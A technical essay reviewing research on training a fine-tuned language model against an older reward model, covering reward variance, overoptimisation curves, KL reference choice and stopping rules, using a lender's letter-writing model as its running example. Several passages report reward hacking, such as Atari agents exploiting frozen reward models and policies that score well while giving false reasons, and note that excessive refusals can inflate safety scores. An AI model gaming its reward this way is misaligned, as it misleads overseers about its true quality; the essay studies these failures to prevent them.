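Malik and colleagues tested both uses with their benchmark, RewardBench 2. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, and about 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users. For the best-of-N test, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to generate 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and chat. Each of 113 reward models then chose one response to each prompt. A reward model's score on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the average result of its choices.

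They then trained the same Tulu policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version of it trained with DPO scored 60.3. They built three of the reward models from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and most of the others from Tulu. They trained the reward models on comparisons from Tulu's own collection, from another called Skywork, or from both.

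| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu, with Tulu comparisons | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built from Tulu, with Skywork comparisons only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three built from Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

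The reward models built from Llama Instruct were the best at choosing responses but poor at training the policy. After training with the one that had the highest benchmark score, 72.9, the policy scored 54.5. It scored 54.2 after training with a reward model that had reversed labels and a benchmark score of 21.9, worse than guessing. Differences in data don't explain this, because with the same comparisons and settings, the policy scored 56.4 with a reward model built from Llama Instruct and 59.5 and 60.3 with two built from Tulu. Scores on three other benchmarks also didn't predict the PPO results.

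Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT are both fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B and share its architecture and tokenizer, so different post-training was enough to cause the problem. That should worry a lender that has just done its own post-training. But the table contains a closer parallel to the lender's case. Two of the nine successful reward models came from a later version of Tulu, after DPO and reinforcement learning, and the earlier policy reached 59.8 and 59.9 when trained with them. The lender's policy and old reward model also descend from one SFT model, whereas Llama Instruct and Tulu diverged right after pretraining. Still, turning a chat model into a letter writer may change it more than Tulu's later training did.

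Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a good reward model's data and training settings to their own model instead of downloading the finished checkpoint.

The experiment doesn't show why the mismatch hurt training. Poor ranking of the policy's initial responses is an unlikely cause, because the best-of-16 test used responses from the same policy, although to different prompts. Training may have pulled Tulu towards Llama's style, since on 977 prompts, reward models ranked responses from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models did. (Similarly, the lender's old reward model might score conversational replies above letters.) The Llama-based scores may also have had a narrower range, which would make the KL penalty relatively stronger. Reducing β from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap, but that reduction may have been too small to offset the difference in range.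 Developers also often start PPO's value function from the reward model's weights, so a mismatch could make the value function worse too.

Other teams have trained policies successfully without matching lineages so carefully. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against an outside 8-billion-parameter reward model. The policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 44.6% to 73.3%. The five ordinary reward models that POLAR's developers tried also helped in most cases.

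Accuracy misses other factors besides lineage. Dou and colleagues found that the 1.8-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of their reward model, POLAR, predicted human preferences about equally well. But when they used each version to train Llama-3.1-8B, its average score on 20 benchmarks reached 52.7 with the smaller version and 56.3 with the larger one.

### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, by Razin and others at Princeton, identifies a property that may explain some of these results. *Reward variance* is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's responses to one prompt:

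$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(R(x,y)-R(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are. A reward model can therefore rank every response correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to produce.

A very simple policy shows why this slows training. Give each response y its own adjustable number θ_y, and turn these numbers into probabilities with a softmax, as a language model does for tokens. The gradient of the average score is then

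$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_y}\mathbb{E}[R] = \pi(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)$$

where R̄ is the average score. Squaring these terms and adding them up gives

$$\|\nabla\|^2 = \sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)^2 = \mathrm{Var}[R]$$

because no probability exceeds 1. The gradient is never longer than the standard deviation of the scores. If that is tiny, the training objective is nearly flat around the current policy and the algorithm barely moves.

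A small gradient could still grow quickly once training starts. The Princeton team proved that this doesn't happen, because the higher derivatives shrink too. For ordinary language models, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\cdot\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The minimum training time applies to raising true quality as well as the reward model's score. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The constant c depends on the size of the rise, the KL penalty, the length of the responses and the network. The proof assumes exact gradients and extremely small steps, so it ignores the noise of real training. Low variance is not a problem for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the order of the scores.

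A reward model's variance also depends on which policy's responses it scores, and the team proved that different starting policies can need different reward models. Their construction uses two good responses, A and B, and starting policies with the same true quality. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and everything else −1, and the other does the same for B. A policy that often writes A and almost never writes B learns quickly from the first reward model. Under the second, nearly everything it writes scores −1, and training can take arbitrarily long. The results are reversed for a policy that often writes B and almost never writes A.

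### When good ranking isn't enough

Suppose half of the original policy's replies are clear and half are vague, and the reward model scores the clear ones 0.9 and the vague ones 0.1. After fine-tuning, half of the lender's letters give the right reason and half give a wrong one. The reward model has seen few such letters, and it scores the right ones 0.52 and the wrong ones 0.48.

| | Original policy's replies | Modified policy's letters |
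|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs of different kinds | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.16 | 0.0004 |
| Relative time to reach 90% good responses, without a KL penalty | 1 | 20 |
| Share of good responses at the optimum, with β = 0.05 | over 99.9% | 69% |

The times are for the simple policy above, where learning speed is proportional to the gap between the scores. The last row shows a separate problem. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of a good response by exp(gap/β), which is e¹⁶ for the original policy but only e^0.8, or about 2.2, for the lender's. At this β, 31% of the lender's letters will still give the wrong reason, however long it trains.

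### What happened in experiments

The Princeton team tested their theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with the gold reward model ArmoRM in place of human raters. They built five reward models from the policy's weights. For each one, they used comparisons of the policy's own responses on a different share of the training prompts, from 0% to 100%, and comparisons of other models' responses on the rest. They made a sixth reward model by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which kept every ranking correct but reduced the average variance to 0.11.

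They trained the policy against each reward model using RLOO. The perfectly accurate reward model improved true quality much more slowly than the less accurate ones, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly but had variances of 0.31 to 0.63. In the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. This advantage may not last, because long training against an inaccurate reward model can lead to overoptimisation.

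Across the six reward models, the gain in true quality after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. These figures warrant caution because there were only six models, and the team had designed one of them to be accurate and slow. In four repeats with a smaller Pythia policy, the correlation with variance was 0.26 to 0.41. Variance was a much better predictor of how fast the reward model's own score rose, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all five versions of the experiment.

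The average of variance and accuracy predicted the true gain better than variance alone in every version. That makes sense, because when the KL penalty is strong, the gain in true quality Q from training to the optimum is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,R)}{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{corr}(Q,R)\;\mathrm{SD}(Q)\;\mathrm{SD}(R)}{\beta}$$

To train the policy well, a reward model's scores must point in the right direction, which accuracy partly measures, and must be spread widely enough. In the earlier three-type example, fine-tuning widens the spread of the scores but changes the covariance from +0.002 to −0.020, so training would make the letters worse.

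The team also trained several policies against four public reward models. Two of these policies come from Llama 3.2 1B. The team fine-tuned one, and the other is Meta's Instruct version. Each cell gives the figure for the team's version, then for Meta's.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.50, 0.26 | 71.6%, 73.1% | 0.280, 0.105 |
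| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.56, 0.32 | 73.7%, 75.8% | 0.278, 0.124 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.60, 0.30 | 73.7%, 75.1% | 0.320, 0.097 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.64, 0.34 | 67.6%, 64.7% | 0.274, 0.101 |

Checking only accuracy would have missed how differently the four reward models worked on the two policies. Three were slightly more accurate on Meta's version, but all four had about half the variance there and improved the policy by less than half as much. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was the best of the four for one policy and the worst for the other.

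Lower variance may not be the whole cause. Meta's version probably had less room to improve, and the gains are only roughly comparable because the team rescaled true quality separately for each policy. They also rescaled the reward models' scores to a total variance of 1 over all prompts and responses, so a reward variance of 0.26 means that 26% of the variance was between responses to the same prompt and the rest was between prompts. When the team repeated the test with GRPO instead of RLOO, the four reward models' results on the team's own Llama policy were too close to tell apart.

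Fine-tuning can also make a policy easier to train. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used one reward function to train two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write formal models of business processes. Only one version had already been fine-tuned on the task. The other version's score for correct syntax stalled at 0.664, well below the fine-tuned version's worst result. The paper's explanation is that the untuned model's attempts were all so poor that ranking them gave mostly noise.

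A lender can measure reward variance without any labels. It could give the same applicants' questions to the original and modified policies, score all the responses with the old reward model, and compare the average variance within each prompt. The Princeton team used 500 prompts with ten responses each. The lender shouldn't rescale the scores separately for each policy, since that could hide the difference.

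### Stretching the scores

If the lender's letters get nearly equal scores, the lender could multiply the scores by 20. In the example above, this would restore the gap of 0.8 and remove both problems. But multiplying real scores also enlarges the errors in them.

Suppose unrelated features, such as the greeting, add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.04 to every score. These errors hardly matter for the original policy's replies, where the gap is 0.8. For the letters, they reduce accuracy to 76%, which would still pass an audit that requires 72%. But the true differences between letters have a variance of 0.0004 and the errors have a variance of 0.0016, so 80% of the variance in the scores the policy learns from is noise. Multiplying the scores by 20 leaves that percentage unchanged. When the Princeton team tried rescaling in preliminary experiments, it didn't change the trends.

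GRPO does a version of this automatically, because it divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Prompts with tiny differences in score then count as much as prompts with large ones. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct against a learned reward model, removing the division raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.7% to 52.6%. On maths problems with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference. *Harnessing the Power of Reinforcement Learning for Language-Model-Based Information Retriever* (2025) describes a more extreme case where dividing inflated a variance of about 0.00001 to 1 and training failed. Training succeeded once the researchers subtracted the group average without dividing.

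Dividing by the rewards' standard deviation can also help. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found the most consistent benefit in the middle of training on maths problems, when reward variance was moderate. In the Princeton experiments, GRPO's gains in true quality were 28% to 43% larger than RLOO's on Meta's Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, where variance was low, but 26% to 55% smaller on a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. These runs used two responses per prompt, so the division kept only the order of the two scores. That would help if the reward model ranks close pairs correctly and hurt if it doesn't.

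The lender can check this with the labels from its audit by calculating accuracy separately for pairs with small gaps in score. Stretching the scores is reasonable if the reward model is right on 75% of those pairs, but would mostly amplify noise if it is right on 52%.

Sampling more responses per prompt is another option, which the Princeton team suggest but didn't test. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in GRPO's updates has a lower limit proportional to the noise variance divided by the product of the reward variance and the number of responses. If reward variance falls to a quarter, the lender needs four times as many responses to keep the limit where it was. In the letters example, where it falls 400-fold, the lender would need 400 times as many, which would take a great deal of compute. Extra samples also don't remove errors that consistently favour one kind of letter.

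With a judge that follows a written rubric, the lender could train on one criterion at a time. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports a variance of 0.10 for a combined score and 0.20 for some single criteria. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because averaging two unrelated criteria halves the variance. But separating the criteria would still let the lender train directly on whether the reason matches the loan file, without mixing in scores for tone or layout.

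### Rebuilding the reward model from the modified policy

To follow the advice to copy the recipe, the lender would start a new reward model from its modified policy and train it on the developer's old comparisons, if it can get them. In early RLHF work, Ziegler and colleagues matched the two models closely by building the reward model from the policy's weights and scaling its scores to have a variance of 1 on that policy's outputs.

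The RewardBench 2 results suggest that matching weights can help without new labels, since changing only the starting model made a 3 or 4 point difference after PPO. The Princeton results suggest that matching weights may not be enough. All five of the reward models trained there started from the policy's weights, but the variance was 0.63 when every comparison came from the policy's own responses and 0.31 when none did. In one repeat, the researchers first fine-tuned the policy on responses from the same dataset as the outside comparisons, and the variance was then about 0.75 with either kind of comparison. Old comparisons seem to work well when they resemble what the policy writes, and the lender's formal letters don't resemble chat replies.

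A cheaper method needs no comparisons at all. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, merged the weights of a fine-tuned language model into a reward model with the same base:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{reward model}}$$

The merged model's final layer, which produces the score, comes from the reward model alone. A reward model based on Llama 2 7B was merged separately with two maths models that other teams had fine-tuned from the same base, using λ = 0.35. Accuracy on maths pairs rose from 68.2% to 79.6% with one and 85.2% with the other. When the reward model chose among 16 answers to school maths problems, merging raised the share of correct choices from 35.3% to between 40% and 41%. Accuracy fell slightly elsewhere, by about 3 points on hard chat pairs and about 1 point on safety pairs.

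The lender's policy and old reward model share a base, so the lender could try merging them in an afternoon, which might teach the reward model the current reason codes. The lender would still need a few labelled pairs to choose λ. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025), which merges text reward models with models that read images, used 400 examples to choose it. Lin and colleagues tested merging only on maths and code, so nobody knows whether it works for finance.

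They also didn't train a policy against a merged reward model, and one of their results suggests that doing so could disappoint. Merging in a coding model raised accuracy on code pairs from 78.9% to 84.3%, but the gap between the scores of good and bad answers shrank steadily as λ increased. With a Mistral reward model, accuracy on maths pairs rose by 30 points, but the share of correct choices in best-of-16 rose by only 2.4 points.

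### Separating the possible causes

RewardBench 2 varied the reward model's starting weights, and the Princeton team varied the comparisons it learned from. An experiment that varied both could show which matters more for a fine-tuned policy. Researchers would take a few policies that others have fine-tuned from one public model. For each policy, they would train four reward models, one for each combination of starting weights (original or modified) and training data (old comparisons or comparisons of the modified policy's responses). They would also make a merged version.

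To test this, researchers would measure each reward model's accuracy and variance on the modified policy's responses, then train the policy against it with RLOO, which has no value function to complicate the results. They would compare the trained policies at the same KL divergence from their starting points. Five policies, with five reward models for each and three random seeds, would require 75 training runs.

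If new weights with old comparisons worked nearly as well as new comparisons, a lender could rebuild its reward model without buying labels, as long as the developer shared its data. If only new comparisons helped, the lender would have to buy them. If accuracy and variance together predicted the results regardless of lineage, the lender could check whether an old reward model was usable before paying for any training.

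## What happens when the modified policy is trained against the old reward model

Accuracy and reward variance describe how a reward model scores the responses a policy writes before training. Training then makes high-scoring responses more common, including the ones the reward model overrates. In the three-type example, polished letters with the wrong reason make up only 2% of the original policy's responses, so an audit before training would have found very little wrong. Training that policy to the optimum raises their share to 17% with β at 0.05, and to 81% with β at 0.02. With β at 0.02, the average score rises from 0.77 to 0.88 while true quality falls from 0.73 to 0.23.

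### A finished reward model in Atari games

In an early test of reuse, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score (*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*). Their reward model predicted a reward at each step from the screen image. It learned from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips of play under two seconds long, and kept learning while the agent trained. In most runs, a program used the true game score to choose the better clip, so human error didn't affect those comparisons.

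They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it, and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still learning, even though a finished reward model should have made its job easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found loopholes in the reward model and its predicted reward rose dramatically while its real score collapsed.

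Agents sometimes found loopholes during ordinary training too, and their scores dipped for a while. But once an exploit became common in an agent's play, it appeared in the clips sent for comparison, and the new labels corrected the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when they gave the reward model no new feedback.

Each frozen reward model had already trained one agent successfully, which is worrying for a lender. It had probably learned to penalise that agent's mistakes, and the new agent made different ones. The lender does have two advantages that the Atari agents lacked, since its policy can already write competently when training starts and RLHF normally includes a KL penalty.

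### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens in language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for people and labelled pairs of the policy's own responses. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against them, and tracked the large model's score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gain in true quality followed two curves:

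$$G_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a measures how much quality the policy gains per unit of distance at first, and b measures how quickly that gain wears off. Setting the derivative of the RL curve to zero gives its peak:

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d_{\text{peak}}) = b\,d_{\text{peak}}$$

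The curve returns to zero at e times the peak's distance. Since KL is the square of d, a policy trained to about 7.4 times the peak's KL has lost everything it gained, and it gets worse as KL increases further.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL. Like stopping early, the KL penalty limited how far the policy moved but didn't improve its quality at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

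*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the RL formula for these curves also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model, so a lender can't avoid overoptimisation by switching to DPO. Correcting for length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. In their simplified model, the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation s, and the gain from any policy obeys

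$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The idea behind it is that the best of n random responses beats the average by about s√(2 log n), and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses. Beyond that, the policy is choosing between responses the data say nothing about. In their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve proportional to √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best achievable gain. If the useful KL grows with log M, ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

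Both teams optimised the same policy that had written the compared responses, so training began where the reward model was most reliable. The lender instead starts from the modified policy, whose 400-token letters were about 20 nats from the original policy. That is more than log(300,000), which is about 12.6. The comparison is rough, because many of those nats may not affect the reward model's error, but the lender can't assume that its own curve will rise at first.

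### Four rounds with a simulated annotator

Retraining the reward model between rounds of RLHF should postpone the peak. Gao and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that splitting a run of total distance d into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final quality. By that formula, the second round would add 0.69·b·d, the third 0.41·b·d and the fourth 0.29·b·d.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy that they had first fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm's example responses. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps with a very light KL penalty (β = 0.0001). Most configurations had eight random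 seeds.

They varied how each round used the data, reward models and policies from earlier rounds:

| What carries over | Options they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Newest only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything joined | Joining everything was best, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward models | Newest only, an average of scores, the lowest score, or averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models |
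| Starting policy | The SFT model, the previous round's policy, or a blend | Restarting from the SFT model was most robust |

In the first round, true quality collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats and ended below zero, the gold reward model's average score. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at high KL, however the data were combined, provided the policy restarted from the SFT model. The joined dataset did better than the alternatives but was also up to four times larger, so its advantage may come from quantity as much as variety. An equal-sized sample from all rounds was only slightly better than the newest data alone.

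Most methods gained little after the third round, which fits the shrinking increments in Gao's formula. The match is only loose because the formula is for training that continues from one round to the next, and the best runs here restarted each round. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds with every method the team tried.

The policy that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round, and its average true quality never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its outputs were so uniform that training had little variety to work with. Wolf and colleagues also blended the weights of each round's starting and finished policies, using the same kind of weighted average as DogeRM. Blended policies improved steadily, and more so with a 160-million-parameter reward model, but they never caught up with restarted ones. Blending also failed to rescue the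 seeds that had overoptimised most, even with a better reward model in later rounds.

### Where the lender could restart

Restarting from the developer's SFT model would lose what the lender's model learned from its loan files, but the lender may have a better checkpoint to restart from. If it fine-tuned on loan files before running RLHF, the checkpoint between those stages has learned from the files but hasn't learned to exploit the reward model. It serves the same purpose as the SFT model did for Wolf and colleagues. A lender that never used the reward model already has such a checkpoint, and the warning from Wolf and colleagues about damaged policies doesn't obviously apply to it.

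If the lender has lost the checkpoint but kept its loan files, it can fine-tune the original policy on them again. This takes some computing time but requires no new labels. It won't help if the loan files contain bad letters, or if the lender picked its training letters by their scores.

Someone who has only the final weights is in the hardest position, but could blend them with the original policy's weights in several proportions and test each blend. Blending loses some of the new skill, and the Wolf results suggest it won't fully repair a badly overoptimised policy. An auditor who suspects overoptimisation should therefore ask for earlier checkpoints before recommending more reinforcement learning.

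### A realignment run and its reference policy

Suppose the lender has a clean history and wants to use the old reward model to reduce false reasons and restore refusals. It gathers loan questions (with the relevant facts from each file) and harmful requests, samples several responses to each, scores them, and updates the policy. The main decision left is which policy the KL penalty should measure distance from.

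In ordinary RLHF, the reference model, the SFT model and the starting policy are normally identical, as *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) explains, so no one has to choose a reference. When others have fine-tuned the model, whoever trains it against the old reward model has to choose between a reference that preserves the new skill and one that keeps the policy where the reward model is most reliable.

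In an invented example of the trade-off, the modified policy gives a true reason in half of its letters and a false one in the other half. The reward model scores chat replies and true letters 0.6 and false letters 0.5, so it ranks the two kinds of letter correctly. β is 0.1. The last column shows the results if the reward model instead overrates false letters at 0.7.

| | Chat reply | Letter, true reason | Letter, false reason | False letters if overrated |
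|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy, untrained | 90% | 8% | 2% | – |
| Modified policy, untrained | 10% | 45% | 45% | – |
| Trained, KL from modified policy | 14% | 63% | 23% | 69% |
| Trained, KL from original policy | 91% | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| Trained, half the penalty from each | 57% | 36% | 7% | 34% |

Measuring from the modified policy preserves the letters but also many of the false reasons, and it leaves the lender exposed if the reward model is wrong. Measuring from the original policy removes nearly all the false reasons, but only because hardly any letters remain.

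The last row uses a result from *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025). With weight α on the modified policy and 1 − α on the original, the optimum is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{mod}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_{\text{orig}}(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

Because this multiplies the two policies' probabilities, anything that either policy almost never writes stays rare. The table therefore makes the original policy look like a better reference than it is, since it assumes that policy writes letters 10% of the time. A real 400-token letter diverges from the original policy by about 20 nats, which subtracts 20β from the reward. With β at 0.05, that is one point on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a perfect letter could not make up for it. Splitting the penalty evenly between the two policies still subtracts half a point.

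For refusals, the original policy is a much better reference for the KL penalty than the modified one. Suppose the original refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, the modified policy refuses it 1% of the time, and β is 0.05. If the old reward model slightly favours helpfulness and scores compliance 0.1 higher than refusal, the optimal policy refuses 72% of the time when the penalty is measured from the original, and 0.1% when it is measured from the modified policy. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the general tendency of this form of KL penalty to concentrate probability where the reference is already confident. Sampling is also a problem, because at a 1% refusal rate only about 15% of groups of 16 responses will include a refusal for the reward model to reward.

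The obvious compromise is to use the original policy as the reference for harmful requests and the modified policy as the reference for loan questions. Two-teacher distillation divides its prompts the same way. With this split, false reasons in loan letters remain the hard case, and the lender has to rely on the reward model there.

A third option is to measure distance from a recent version of the policy and keep updating that reference, which produced most of OCRM's gain on summaries. This improves training near the current policy but doesn't limit how far the policy moves in total, so the lender would need another way to decide when to stop.

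### What the reference guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the definition, the reward model's scores must have a known correlation r with true quality on the reference policy's outputs. Hacking occurs when the trained policy's true quality is lower than the reference policy's.

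This leads to a guarantee. Rescale R and Q to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and write R = rQ + √(1−r²)·U, where U is the part of the score unrelated to quality. Taking averages under the trained policy, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to U, gives for positive r

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^2] - 1$$

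Here w is the trained policy's importance weight relative to the reference policy. If r is 0.6 and χ² is 1, an increase of more than 0.8 standard deviations in the average score guarantees that true quality has improved. For whole letters, χ² is usually far too large to guarantee any improvement this way. In simulated environments, penalising χ² over the situations a policy visits prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on its choice of actions.

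The lender needs to estimate r under the policy it measures distance from. In the three-type example, r is 0.39 under the original policy and −0.81 under the modified one. The developer's old test data can be used to estimate the first value. If the lender measures distance from its own policy, it needs the second, which it can estimate only with new labels. If that value is negative, the lender has a reason not to start training against the old reward model.

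### Reasoning models and an off-the-shelf reward model

The closest real example of this kind of repair involves reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. Training for reasoning can weaken safety. On the deception questions in AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions where higher scores are safer, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35, compared with 0.91 for an ordinary Qwen chat model of the same size.

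In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) trained this model and Qwen3-8B against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing reward model from another family, without retraining the reward model. They compared the results with supervised fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of safe example responses, using the same prompts for both.

| Model | AttaQ safety | AIR-Bench refusals | AIME 2024 maths | GPQA science |
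|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.37 | 0.26 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.59 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| with RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.73 | 0.40 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| with supervised fine-tuning | 0.78 | 0.51 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| with RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

Reinforcement learning against someone else's reward model restored much of the policy's missing safety without seriously reducing its skill. This is encouraging for whoever supplies the reward model, and it weakens the case that a reward model must share the policy's lineage.

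AttaQ's safety scores come from another reward model, which may share some of Skywork's preferences. GPT-4o judged AIR-Bench separately, and the gains there were large, so shared preferences are unlikely to explain all of the improvement. But AIR-Bench counts refusals of risky requests, so a model that refused too much would also score well, and the maths and science tests wouldn't reveal the excessive refusals. Jia and colleagues note that they did not test targeted attacks or models above 8 billion parameters.

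Refusing is also easy to reward, for the same reason that crude weight edits can restore it. These results provide less evidence about whether training against an old reward model could stop a policy from giving false reasons.

### Whether cautious earlier training helps

The lender doesn't control how the developer trained the original policy. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy that stayed close to familiar outputs is less safe to train further. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three levels of conservatism, then trained each version on school maths problems against three small reward models. Their measure of hacking adds up the periods when the reward model's score, relative to its starting value, had grown more than accuracy had. The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

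The evidence is weak because three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six by chance. The team also used a stronger penalty in the second stage for the more conservative versions, so the earlier training wasn't the only difference between them.

The measure looks unreliable. For the least conservative version, the gap between relative score and relative accuracy fell to about −3 million. The formula divides accuracy by its starting value plus roughly 0.0000001, so measured accuracy probably started at zero and rose to about 36%. Negative gaps count as zero hacking, which would make that version look safe for a reason unrelated to conservatism.

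Sahoo and colleagues' explanation, that conservative training narrows a policy's outputs, doesn't fit their data well either. Entropy, a measure of how varied the outputs are, was nearly the same for all three versions (0.81 to 0.82). The proof in the appendix shows entropy rising with conservatism, which contradicts the proposition it is meant to support. The most conservative version's outputs were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. The reward models disagreed more about those outputs, which might deserve a larger study. For now, Sahoo and colleagues don't give a lender much reason to prefer a less conservative original policy.

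### When to stop

A fixed KL limit is the simplest stopping rule, but nobody knows the right number for a given run. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests a limit of about 7.6 nats at most for 1,000 comparisons. Wolf and colleagues trained their first reward model on 1,000 comparisons, and the policy didn't collapse until about 200 nats. The two groups used different methods, though. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N sampling and an idealised form of RL that reweights stored samples. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a limit from one method shouldn't be applied to another.

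The lender could instead fit Gao's curve to its own early checkpoints. Suppose people's ratings show a gain of 0.8 at 4 nats and 1.2 at 16 nats. Then a is 0.50 and b is 0.144, which puts the peak at about 139 nats. If the second gain had been 1.1, the predicted peak would be at 46 nats. Two noisy measurements aren't enough to determine when to stop training, though they may show that the curve is already bending.

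Direct comparison is more dependable. The lender saves a checkpoint every few nats, and its compliance staff compare each checkpoint's letters with the starting policy's. They have the loan files open but don't know which policy wrote which letter. About 153 pairs give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60%. The lender should stop training when the win rate stops rising, even if the reward model's score is still rising, and go back to the best checkpoint. It should then confirm that choice on a fresh set of pairs, because the best of several noisy results will look better than it is.

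Between those comparisons, a second reward model trained on different data can provide a warning with little effort. If the score used in training keeps rising while the second model's score levels off, the next round of human comparisons should come early.

### Drawing the curve for a modified policy

None of these studies plots Gao's curve for a policy that someone else had fine-tuned. To plot it, researchers could start with an open policy that has a matching reward model and take six fine-tuned versions of the policy, four trained only on business data and two also trained against the reward model. They would then train each version and the original against the frozen reward model. The KL reference would be the modified policy, the original, or one of the two chosen for each prompt. At regular KL intervals, people would compare the outputs with those of each run's starting policy. A parallel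 set of runs would use a reward model retrained on the modified policy's outputs.

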